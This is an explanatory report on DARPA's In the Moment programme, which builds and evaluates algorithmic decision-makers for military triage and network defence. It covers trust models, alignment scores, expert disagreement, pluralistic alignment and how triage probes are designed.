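# Building trusted algorithmic decision-makers for high-stakes military operations

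## What military algorithmic decision-makers are and what trusting them means

An algorithmic decision-maker is software that either chooses an action itself or recommends one. Several defence programmes are trying to build such software for urgent decisions on which experienced people disagree. The one with the fullest public record is In the Moment (ITM), opened in 2022 by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its main test case is triage, the sorting of casualties by priority for treatment, given the situation and available resources.

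A medic with a small unit, hours from the nearest hospital, might have four casualties and supplies for perhaps two of them. Software on a tablet could rank the four and leave the choice to the medic. This is decision support, in which software ranks, recommends or drafts options while a person makes the decision. The medic could instead let the software choose and treat people in the order it gives. This is delegation, the handing of a decision to another person or system. The two might look the same when the medic agrees with the ranking, since either way the medic starts at the top of the list. They differ in practice when the medic would have picked somebody else, or has too little training to pick at all. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), gives two motivating examples, one of which concerns soldiers with limited medical training who have to make triage decisions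 at the point of injury.

The software's choices depend on how people configure it. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates this with two injured people, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. One version of the software treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are more severe. Another version, instructed to give weight to "moral desert" (how far a person deserves help), treats the other casualty first. Neither version is malfunctioning, but a medic who goes strictly by severity has good reason to delegate decisions only to the first.

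In ITM, a decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how a person decides, such as risk aversion, a leaning towards moral desert, or a preference for saving the most lives. The aligned version of a piece of software has information about a target person's attributes, and the baseline version is the same software without that information.

### In, on and off the loop

Writers on military automation usually describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene. When the human is off the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. The medic might approve the software's decision on each casualty, watch the software direct an assistant and stop it if something looks wrong, or follow whatever comes next on the screen while busy with a tourniquet.

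The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" (or "off the loop") come mostly from the debate about weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator is in the loop, and the weapon engages only targets the operator has selected. With a human-supervised weapon, the operator is on the loop and can monitor and halt the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the operator is out of the loop, and the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

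The distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is not always firm. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive says the operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop. The engineering therefore does not determine the human's role, which depends largely on doctrine and operating procedure. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons, although officials often speak as if it did.

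The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not apply to ITM's triage software or to the network-defence software that ITM took up later.

### What it means to trust software

A medic who delegates decisions to software with no human in the loop has to trust it. DARPA took its definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another", based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This definition suits ITM because no one monitors or controls the software once the human is off the loop.

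Their model starts with the truster's propensity, a general and fairly stable willingness to trust others. Propensity matters most when the medic knows nothing yet about the system. The model then adds perceived trustworthiness, which has three parts. Ability is competence at a given task, and it may not carry over to another task. Benevolence is the belief that the trustee wants to do the truster good. Integrity is the belief that the trustee keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a mentor may mean well but ruin someone's career because he doesn't understand the company.

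The truster next weighs this trust against the perceived risk of the situation. If trust is greater, the truster takes the risk, which for the medic means handing the decision to the software. A medic with the same trust in the software might therefore let it rank four people with broken bones but not let it choose between two who are bleeding to death. A good or bad outcome then changes how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity the next time.

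ITM uses a narrower version of this model. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), ITM's first manager, describes the trust the programme is interested in as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. He contrasts this with the usual practice in AI of basing trust on technical measures such as error rates. ITM instead looks at risk tolerance, rule following, expertise and values, which are human characteristics that developers could build into software. To compare software with people, researchers compute an alignment score, which measures how closely a system's pattern of decisions matches that of a chosen person or group.

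DARPA uses the alignment score as a proxy for perceived risk, which fits awkwardly into the model. Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk as the truster's beliefs about likely gains and losses, apart from anything to do with the particular party being trusted. An alignment score describes only that party. It seems to belong under integrity, which concerns whether the software follows principles that the medic accepts. If the score is treated as a measure of risk, a high score could be mistaken for evidence that the situation is safe. A medic may share all of the software's priorities and still face a decision too grave to delegate. Shared priorities also don't prove ability, though DARPA does list subject-matter expertise among the attributes of interest.

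It is also unclear whether the model covers software. Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, and they limit trust to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they argue, but does not trust the weather. A triage program is not clearly like a colleague or like the weather, and benevolence in particular is hard to attribute to it. ITM partly avoids this problem by modelling the software on trusted people. A medic who relies on it may then be trusting the surgeons whose decisions shaped it, provided the software decides as they would.

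Trust is a state of the medic, while trustworthiness is whether the software would in fact choose well. Perceived trustworthiness, the term in Mayer's model, is the medic's estimate of the software's trustworthiness and can be badly wrong. People can hand decisions to a poor system that resembles them, or refuse a good one out of habit. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. A finding that professionals will delegate to software is evidence about the professionals, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they are right to delegate.

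Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from behaviour that only looks trusting. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a manager would punish any misconduct, or because there is no alternative. Similarly, a soldier who uses the software on a commander's orders may not trust it. ITM avoids this problem by giving people a free choice. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes DARPA's plan to have triage professionals read decisions without knowing whether a person, an aligned algorithm or a baseline algorithm made them, and then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA classes this as a behavioural measure of trust. By Mayer's standard it is closer to a measure of willingness, since the participants' choices put no real patients at risk.

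### How DARPA organised the work

DARPA's call, published in March 2022, concerns difficult decisions that people must make under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Trusted experts often disagree on these decisions, and no agreed right answer exists. Developers therefore lack ground truth, the agreed correct answers against which they normally train and score an AI system. In the procedure the call describes, researchers write scenarios containing probes, which are single questions designed to reveal a decision-maker attribute. They put the probes to trusted experts to work out how the experts' attributes are distributed, then put the same probes to the software to see where it falls in that distribution.

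The two motivating examples differ in whom the software should resemble. For small units in the field, DARPA imagined a carefully chosen group of experienced triage decision-makers, who need not agree with one another and whose ways of deciding would become the standard across the force. In the other example, a combat support hospital under a senior surgeon, the software should match that surgeon, who would probably bear responsibility for its decisions. The surgeon and the software would go through a round of questions and answers before anyone used it on patients.

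DARPA split the programme into four technical areas and named the teams in June 2023 (DARPA, *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*, 2023).

| Technical area | Task | Teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Decision-maker characterisation | Measure how trusted people decide and produce the alignment score | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
| 2. Human-aligned algorithms | Build the software that decides | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
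| 3. Evaluation | Design and run the tests | CACI International |
| 4. Policy and practice | Advise on law, ethics and defence policy | University of Maryland Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

Parallax's team also includes Drexel University, Knexus Research and a US Navy medical research unit in Dayton, according to Drexel's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*.

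The call's conflict-of-interest rule barred any organisation from holding both the evaluation contract and a contract in either of the first two areas, so the evaluator could not also be a builder. This rule is sensible, and more than many AI developers impose on themselves, but the separation is incomplete. The builders supply both the baseline version and the aligned one, so they help set the standard that their own product must beat.

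DARPA also excluded hardware and sensing from the teams' work, and the software receives a description of each casualty in a form it can process. A neighbouring programme, the DARPA Triage Challenge, addresses how to obtain that information. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) presents a casualty assessment system developed through that programme. Elsewhere in the US military, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool that is plainly decision support, though the stakes are at least as high as in triage. The Air Force also has plans for AI agents, and Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with them will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

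### The phases, and the programme in late 2026

The first phase was planned to last 24 months and cover triage by small units in austere conditions, with software that matches a group. The second, lasting 18 months, would cover mass-casualty events, which overwhelm the available medical help, with software that matches an individual. Both phases had numerical targets, and the second was also meant to produce a draft certification model. A 12-month third phase, in a field chosen by a government partner, depended on funding and results.

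According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Phase 2 began in April 2025 and added cyber defence, a subject the 2022 call had not planned. The addition makes sense because defenders of a network have to balance confidentiality (keeping data from intruders), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping services running). Restoring a compromised server removes the intruder but also interrupts service for legitimate users, and reasonable people will disagree about when that is worth it.

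Phase 2 was originally due to end around October 2026. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a Kitware paper under the same contract as the company's earlier ITM work, appeared that month. It describes a way to steer a software agent that defends a simulated network towards one of the three priorities without retraining it. In one variant, the steering switches on only when the agent detects an attack on a relevant server. So the research was still producing results at that point, though DARPA does not appear to have announced a third phase. Other ITM researchers have applied the methods to civilian decisions, as in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

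The cyber work departs from the original idea in where the agent's target comes from. In triage, it comes from the measured decisions of trusted people. Mujtaba and colleagues start from a stated operational priority and leave learning from human feedback to future work, so their agent may follow that priority faithfully without resembling any particular defender. Mayer's point about ability also applies here, so professionals' willingness to delegate triage is weak evidence about whether network operators would delegate to such an agent.

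DARPA and its contractors have also described the human's role in different ways. The 2022 call ruled out approaches that need a human in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, during evaluation or in operational use. A year later, when DARPA named the teams, it reported that Turek expected the advances to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones in which people can override the algorithm. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) again gives the aim as algorithms that people trust to decide independently. Kitware names human-off-the-loop delegation as the focus of Phase 2, but writes in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that its AI "supports human judgment rather than overriding it".

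Some of this is probably salesmanship, since Kitware is also offering its tools to hospitals and businesses. It is also possible to study the hardest case, with the human off the loop, while expecting to field a system that leaves the human more control. But a medic who delegates outright decides once, beforehand, whether the software deserves it, while a medic with an override must decide for each casualty whether to use it. A test of willingness to delegate doesn't measure how well people make those repeated decisions.

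## How the work differs from ordinary AI development

Most AI development starts from answers that people already agree on. To build a program that finds fractures in X-rays, a team collects several thousand X-rays and asks radiologists to label each one "fracture" or "no fracture". The team sets some of the X-rays aside and trains the program on the rest, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. It then tests the program on the X-rays it set aside and releases it if the error rate is low enough.

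In its 2022 call, DARPA cites two well-known collections of labelled examples, ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for language tasks, and explains that they work because people agree on the right answers. Developers use a program's error rate on such examples to improve the program, and buyers use it to decide whether to trust the program. When experts disagree about the labels, the error rate becomes a poor guide for both.

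### When experts disagree about the labels

Developers often settle disagreement among experts by majority vote. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a scan that six of ten experts call positive then gets the same label as one that all ten call positive. Suppose ten experts answer 100 questions, agreeing on 50 and splitting six to four on the other 50. Scored against the majority, the average expert gets 80%, because four of the ten count as wrong on every split question. A program that always sides with the majority gets 100%. It looks much better than the experts, even though four of the ten would reject its answer on half of the questions.

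Having a single expert supply the labels doesn't solve the problem. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of two blood specialists who disagree about whether a bone marrow cell is a plasma cell. If one supplies all the labels, the program learns that person's version of the standard. A score of 94% then means the program matched those labels 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right about 94% of patients.

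The disagreement is also hard to recover later. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous", even though the edibility of some was unknown and nobody kept a record of which.

In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) tested three language models on triage. Kohane, a physician, went through 200 pairs of invented patients and chose which of each pair a doctor should see first, then gave the models the same pairs. He measured their agreement with him using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' average scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.34 on pairs marked as easy and from 0.01 to 0.11 on hard pairs. The models are now old, so the gap between easy and hard pairs matters more than the scores themselves. But Kohane was the only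 judge, so the low scores on hard pairs might mean that the models chose badly or that other doctors would have disagreed with him too. He also made a small change to the standard, so that patients with eye pain always came first, and this changed the models' ranking.

One way to handle disagreement among experts is to record it in the data, for example by labelling a scan "60% positive" instead of "positive". This makes sense if the experts disagree because the image is unclear, but less sense if they disagree about what matters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement in experts' safety ratings of mental health AI to their different professional frameworks and norms. An average of two frameworks may be a position that nobody holds, and a medic with one tourniquet still has to choose which casualty gets it.

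### The comparison with self-driving cars

Driving also involves hard choices. According to DARPA's call, developers handle them by fixing risk values in the simulation that trains a self-driving car, such as how much worse it is to hit a cyclist than a parked van. They set these values before release, without consulting the car's future passengers. DARPA accepts that this may be reasonable for cars, because the rules of the road hardly change from day to day. But rules of engagement (the limits on when and how forces may act) and commander's intent (what the commander wants the operation to achieve) vary between situations and can change during one. "Baking in one-size-fits-all risk values won't work", Turek said in DARPA's announcement of the programme.

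The call adds that a driver has no independent way to find out how the car weighs risks, so the driver's trust depends at first on confidence in the manufacturer and then on experience. Car insurance may soften the consequences when the car makes a choice the driver would not have made, but nothing equivalent exists for difficult military decisions.

This is a good argument for software that people can adjust after release, but a much weaker one for the claim that right answers don't exist. Suppose a commander tells medics to return as many soldiers as possible to duty within a day, and the next morning changes the aim to saving the most lives. The best order of treatment may change, but under either aim somebody can check afterwards who returned to duty or who survived. A developer could handle such changes by adding a setting for the current aim, but experts might still disagree about cases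 in which the aim is clear.

ITM's approach can also go out of date, because a surgeon's profile measured in peacetime fixes values in advance. Replacing a profile should be easier than retraining a car's software, though. DARPA did ask for software that reproduces a person's attributes in the contexts where that person shows them, since those attributes may change from one scenario to another.

### The substitute from medical imaging

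Medical image analysis inspired DARPA's approach to disagreement among experts. Radiologists who outline the same organ on the same scan often draw different boundaries, and there may be no agreed true boundary. Researchers therefore compare an algorithm's outline with the spread of the experts' outlines. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) credits Chalana and Kim (1997) with the standard that a good algorithm agrees with experts at least as well as they agree with each other. *RIDGE* (2024), a guideline for assessing programs that outline structures in medical images, also suggests comparing a program's outline with the range of several experts' outlines.

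A simplified version of the test reduces the outline to one number. Suppose four radiologists place the edge of an organ 40, 42, 43 and 47 millimetres from a fixed point. The two who differ most are 7 millimetres apart, so an algorithm is within the experts' range if its edge is within 7 millimetres of all four of theirs. An edge at 45 passes because it is at most 5 millimetres from any expert's, while an edge at 49 fails because it is 9 millimetres from the lowest.

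A single scan proves little, so researchers count how often the algorithm passes over many scans. With four experts, an algorithm that is interchangeable with them should pass only 60% of the time. The experts and the algorithm make five outlines, and two of the five are the furthest apart. The algorithm's outline will be one of those two in 2/5 of the scans, and it then falls outside the experts' range. With n experts, the expected pass rate is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

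Chalana and Kim had expected an algorithm's measurements to fall within the range of four experts' measurements 80% of the time. Alberola-López, Martin-Fernandez and Ruiz-Alzola (2004) corrected this figure to 60% in *Comments on: A Methodology for Evaluation of Boundary Detection Algorithms on Medical Images*, which changed some of the results. In one set of fetal ultrasound images, the algorithm's measurement of head width fell within the experts' range 48.5% of the time. This is clearly below 80%, but the shortfall from 60% could be due to chance. Alberola-López and colleagues also calculated that a set of 44 heart images was too small to reliably catch a failing algorithm unless its pass rate was about 36% below the expected rate.

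DARPA expected its evaluators to supply a pool of perhaps three to five trusted decision-makers. Software that matched them perfectly would pass this test only 50% of the time with a pool of three and 67% with a pool of five. A high failure rate against a small pool therefore doesn't by itself show that the software is bad.

ITM's proposed version compares attributes instead of single answers, and it scores software by how many experts are close to it, not merely by whether it falls within their range. This is an improvement because software can be within the range without resembling any of the experts. For example, if four surgeons' tolerance for risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, software at 0.5 is in range but far from all of them. DARPA asked bidders how their scores would handle several clusters of experts, and for Phase 1 it told developers to aim for the largest.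 That is workable, but it is another form of majority vote, and the largest cluster in a pool of five might be only two people.

The analogy has a deeper weakness. An organ has an edge even if the scan doesn't show it clearly, so the spread of expert judgments stands in for a fact that a surgeon might later uncover. But nobody can later uncover whether a casualty's past conduct should count against them. For a question like that, the spread is the whole standard rather than an estimate of some further fact.

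### What the experts' spread leaves out

Experts can share an error. If all four radiologists learned at the same hospital to draw the boundary 5 millimetres too tight, their range is wrong, and an algorithm that finds the true edge may fall outside it. The skin-lesion survey distinguishes noise, which is variation between experts or in one expert at different times, from bias, which is a systematic departure from the ideal. Comparing an algorithm with the experts' range allows for noise but can't detect a bias they all share. A pool of military surgeons with the same training would have this problem, however carefully DARPA chose them.

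The spread among experts also depends on what they have seen. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy* reports that automatic outlines reduced the variation between 11 radiation oncologists by 30% on one measure and 35% on another. The software may have removed careless differences, or the oncologists may have deferred to it. Either way, if an evaluator measures the spread after the experts have worked with the software, the result partly reflects the software's influence.

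A decision can be checked against its outcome, whether or not people agree about the decision. In radiotherapy, *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* notes a link between bad outlines of healthy organs and increased toxicity. Many military decisions can be checked this way too. A hospital can find out whether a casualty was bleeding internally, and a network team can find out whether an intruder was in a server. DARPA based its numerical targets on research into how accurately nurses triage patients, which assumes that some triage answers are right and others wrong.

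Outcomes are also a limited way to judge decisions. If a medic treats one casualty first and the other dies, nobody sees what would have happened if the medic had reversed the order. Evaluators would need many similar cases, or a simulation they had good reason to trust. They would also have to know what the medic was trying to achieve, since a choice that saves the most lives may not return the most soldiers to duty.

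### How far the contrast still holds

DARPA contrasted its work with systems trained on agreed answers, but developers now shape commercial chatbots largely by other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer, without needing a correct response in advance.

Developers also write principles for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's document on how its models should behave. The document contains hard rules that users can't override, defaults that users can change, and an order of authority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI argues, much as DARPA does, that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but can't settle which trade-offs to make between values.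 Letting users change defaults also addresses part of DARPA's objection to fixed risk values.

Preference training still tends to favour the average person. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises it for smoothing over legitimate differences, but says developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve them. Adams, Hu and their colleagues at Kitware, an ITM contractor, make a similar criticism in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025).

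Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much a group average hides about individual preferences. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, they asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot responses to contested questions and to rate or write criteria for a good response. The full dataset covers 986 questions and keeps conflicting criteria. In a follow-up test, scores built from these criteria matched the crowd's ranking of pairs of responses about 75% of the time, but predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A surgeon who will be accountable for the software's decisions therefore has reason to want more than a group average.

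Research on aligning AI with such differences is called pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views that people support, as decision support might do by showing a medic every defensible order of treatment. Steerable pluralism means following one specified perspective, such as a particular surgeon's. ITM's aim of matching a chosen person is of this kind. Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a population. It suits opinion research better than triage, because if six in ten surgeons would treat one casualty first, software that copied the proportions would in effect decide by a weighted random draw.

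Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to steering without becoming more faithful, so they compare its distance from the human target before and after steering. Suppose a surgeon puts the most severely injured first in 80% of cases, and the unsteered software does so in 65%. When steered to favour severity, the software does so in 100%. It has moved in the right direction, but its distance from the surgeon has grown from 15 percentage points to 20. Group averages can also be misleading. If half the surgeons choose an option 80% of the time and the other half 20%, software that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall average of 50%.

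Other recent work is relevant to how well such methods generalize. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model to match the spread of answers in American opinion surveys. Its average distance from people's answers (0 is a perfect match) was 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. But training could have odd side effects on other tasks, and a version trained on answers from a game show lost some of its creative ability. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to retest software whenever it is moved from triage to another job. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steer a model towards different values without retraining it, and test the method in healthcare among other areas. Their system selects the relevant values automatically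 from the situation, whereas ITM's triage work takes them from a person someone has chosen to trust.

The absence of ground truth no longer sets ITM apart from commercial AI. ITM is still unusual in trying to match the judgment of a few trusted experts, for decisions that the software may make without anyone's approval.

### Sorting decisions by the standard that fits

A decision such as whom to treat first usually involves several questions, which may need different standards. Evaluators can separate the questions and classify each one before choosing a test.

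1. Ask whether later evidence could show an answer to be wrong. If it could, score the software against that evidence, even if experts disagree at the time. The experts' spread can serve as a stopgap while the evidence is missing.
2. If evidence can't settle the question, ask whether a law, an order or a binding protocol does. If so, test whether the software complies. When no human will be in the loop, somebody also has to write down beforehand which rule prevails in a conflict.
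3. Give the experts the same facts and rules, and see whether they still disagree. If the disagreement disappears, it was about facts or rules, and the question belongs under one of the first two steps. If it persists, the question turns on values, and the fitting standard is how closely the software matches a chosen person or group.

| Kind of question | Example in triage | Example in network defence | Standard |
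| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable answer | Is this casualty bleeding internally? | Has an intruder reached this server? | Error rate against later evidence |
| Governed by a rule | Does the protocol require a tourniquet here? | Do orders forbid shutting this service down? | Compliance with the rule |
| Turns on values | Should one casualty with poor chances come before two with lesser injuries? | Is keeping data secret worth an hour's interruption? | Alignment with a chosen person or group |

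Somebody still has to choose the person or group, and to decide which of their values the software may adopt. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that any steerable system requires a decision about which attributes are acceptable. The case of the thief and the person who tried to stop him shows why this decision comes after checking whether a rule already settles the question. Which of them is more badly injured is a matter of fact. If the two are wounded soldiers in a war between states, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first, so moral desert cannot count, even though whether it should looks like a question of values.

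ITM's research blurs this boundary in places. *ALIGN* uses a triage dataset that treats "protocol focus" as one of six attributes, alongside moral desert and risk aversion. That is reasonable for guidance that leaves room for judgement, but if a rule is binding, software modelled on a surgeon who ignores it could earn a high alignment score by breaking it. Treating a factual question as a matter of values is just as risky, because the software could keep copying the experts' mistake long after it was evident from hospital records.

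## Measuring how trusted people decide

When a question depends on values, evaluators can score software only against a chosen person or group, so someone must first measure how those people decide. In ITM, this job went to Raytheon's BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech). Both roughly follow the procedure in DARPA's call. They recruit trusted people, choose attributes, write probes, turn the answers into a profile and score the software against it.

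### Choosing the people

In its 2022 call, DARPA wanted the reference pool (the people whose decisions set the standard) to come from a population that others already trust with critical decisions such as triage. Members of the pool answer independently. While developing their methods, the measurement teams had to find their own experts, separate from the small pool the evaluator would supply for the formal tests. This was sensible because a method can easily work on the people used to develop it but fail on others.

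"Already trusted" is a test of reputation, though, and the procedure doesn't check whether a surgeon's patients did better than other surgeons' patients. Experienced military surgeons are also hard to recruit because they are few and busy. For a follow-up project, DARPA prefers military participants but accepts comparable civilians if recruitment proves difficult (*HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

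### Choosing the attributes

DARPA told the teams to base their attributes on an existing theory of decision-making. SoarTech's theory comes largely from researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) introduces it with the case of Sunrise Hospital in Las Vegas, which received more than 200 gunshot victims after the October 2017 mass shooting. Two familiar accounts of decision-making fit that night badly. One is that people compare the expected results of their options, which takes time and information, and the other is that experts recognise a familiar pattern and repeat what worked before, which takes experience of something similar.

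Smith and colleagues' model instead divides a decision into assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out, followed by learning as a team. Experts can differ in what they notice, which option they pick and when they act. SoarTech's main triage scenarios cover only forming a plan, according to *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025). A profile from those scenarios describes which casualty a medic would choose, but not how quickly the medic would notice that someone had stopped breathing or how long the medic would hesitate. Two medics with identical profiles could therefore lose different numbers of patients.

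BBN describes its approach in most detail in work published with Kitware and Kairos Research. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses six attributes chosen from earlier psychological research and interviews with triage experts. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) defines four others that the evaluation team used later. The table shows what a high score means for each of these attributes and for two that SoarTech used.

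| Attribute | A person with a high score | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of life | Puts saving the greatest number of people ahead of treating the worst injured | SoarTech |
| Quality of life | Favours patients who are likely to function well after treatment | SoarTech |
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when this seems to waste time or effort | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
| Fairness | Values nobody more because of group, identity or past actions | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
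| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
| Continuing care | Keeps treating the current patient instead of switching to a new one | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if this means withholding care from those it is unlikely to help | BBN, Kitware and Kairos |
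| Merit focus | Gives weight to a patient's moral responsibility for the situation | Later ITM tests |
| Affiliation focus | Favours patients with closer ties to the person's own military unit | Later ITM tests |
| Personal safety | Puts their own safety first when danger threatens | Later ITM tests |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found | Later ITM tests |

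Several of these overlap. Volume of life and utilitarianism are close to the same thing. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, rules out valuing patients by their past actions, while moral desert requires it, so nobody can consistently score high on both. This matters when researchers combine attributes into one overall score, because they may count the same preference twice. (Whether software should copy a preference for one's own unit at all is a separate question.)

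DARPA has also changed what it means by an attribute. The 2022 call listed subject-matter expertise among the characteristics of interest, but in the 2025 answers DARPA describes a key attribute as something that shapes an expert's decision "outside of their competence and expertise". Its examples are values, how much information a person needs before deciding, and how the person handles uncertainty. The narrower definition seems better, because software that copies a surgeon's values shouldn't also copy gaps in the surgeon's knowledge.

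Bidders asked DARPA twice whether a standard set of attributes existed, and both times it answered no. In August 2025, more than two years after the ITM teams had started work, DARPA was still asking researchers, in an *SBIR* call for small businesses, to validate the hypothesis that attributes are "identifiable and measurable".

### Writing a probe

A probe has to make people with different values choose differently, without making one answer look foolish. DARPA expected most probes to be forced choices, in which a person picks from a short list, because it is harder to tell which attribute lies behind an open answer. Answering must not require medical knowledge beyond what is in a set of documents the evaluator selects. The agency capped the questions at a few hundred for a whole field such as small-unit triage. It hoped that service members might one day answer probes themselves, as the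 last step before accepting a system for use.

SoarTech wrote ten probes for volume of life. In the one that Cohn and colleagues illustrate, the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. The following probe is invented, but has the same format:

> An explosion has injured two soldiers. You are the only medic, and evacuation is an hour away.
>
> **Casualty A** is unconscious, with chest and abdominal wounds and a barely detectable pulse. A's chance of survival is 20% if you start with A, 5% if you start with B, and zero if you leave A alone.
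>
> **Casualty B** is conscious and bleeding from the thigh. B's chance of survival is 85% if you start with B, 40% if you start with A, and 30% if you leave B alone.
>
> What do you do?
>
> 1. Treat only B.
> 2. Treat B, then A.
> 3. Move back and forth between the two.
> 4. Treat A, then B.
> 5. Treat only A.

The second answer should have the top score for volume of life, because treating B and then A saves 0.9 lives on average (0.85 + 0.05), while treating only B saves 0.85. A researcher might mistakenly score the answers in order as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, since the list runs from full priority for the survivable casualty to full priority for the worst injured. But a medic who picks the first answer is showing a willingness to withhold care, which SoarTech's first study measured as a separate attribute. The mistake is easy to spot here because the probe includes exact survival chances.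 Without them, a panel of experts could easily make it.

It is difficult to decide how much information a scenario should include. DARPA asked for "psychological fidelity", meaning that a scenario should put people through the same mental processes and stresses as the real decision. Time pressure and limited information both help. But in a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, SoarTech found that participants often lacked the clarity to apply their own strategies with confidence. The team then added TRISS scores, which estimate how severe an injury is from vital signs and other data. Showing people how badly each casualty is hurt reveals their priorities more clearly, but it also makes the decision easier than the one a medic faces in the field.

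### From answers to a profile

In SoarTech's foundation study, ten medical professionals and laypeople worked through three written triage scenarios. Experts scored their answers on three attributes: willingness to deny or withdraw care, priority given to quality of life, and priority given to mission success. SoarTech had chosen these attributes with advice from a retired Army surgeon. The scores formed distinct clusters when plotted, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that researchers can systematically capture individual decision-making styles.

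This is thin evidence for that conclusion. Cohn and colleagues report 28 probe responses in total, which is fewer than three per person if the total covers all ten people. Each point on their plot is a single response, so the clusters are groups of answers and not necessarily groups of people. The study mixed professionals with laypeople, so some of the variation may reflect medical knowledge instead of values. A study of this size can show that people answer such probes differently, but to show that each person has a style, researchers would need the same people to answer similarly on new probes.

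The simplest way to represent a person's answers is to average them, but an average hides how the answers vary. Suppose one medic answers ten probes with six scores of 1 and four of 0, while another has six of 0.5 and four of 0.75. Both average 0.6. The first medic swings between extremes, perhaps because some feature of the cases matters a great deal, while the second compromises every time. Software that aimed for 0.6 could resemble the second medic fairly well but would almost never do what the first one does.

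SoarTech compared the two ways of representing a target in a small internal trial, the metrics refinement evaluation. Its probes covered maximisation (looking for the best option instead of settling for a good enough one), orthodoxy and sacred values, in settings that ranged from deserts to submarines. With single-number targets, alignment scores typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale that went up to 1, even when the researchers had crafted the software's decisions to match the target perfectly. A developer can't tell from such scores whether a change to the software has helped.

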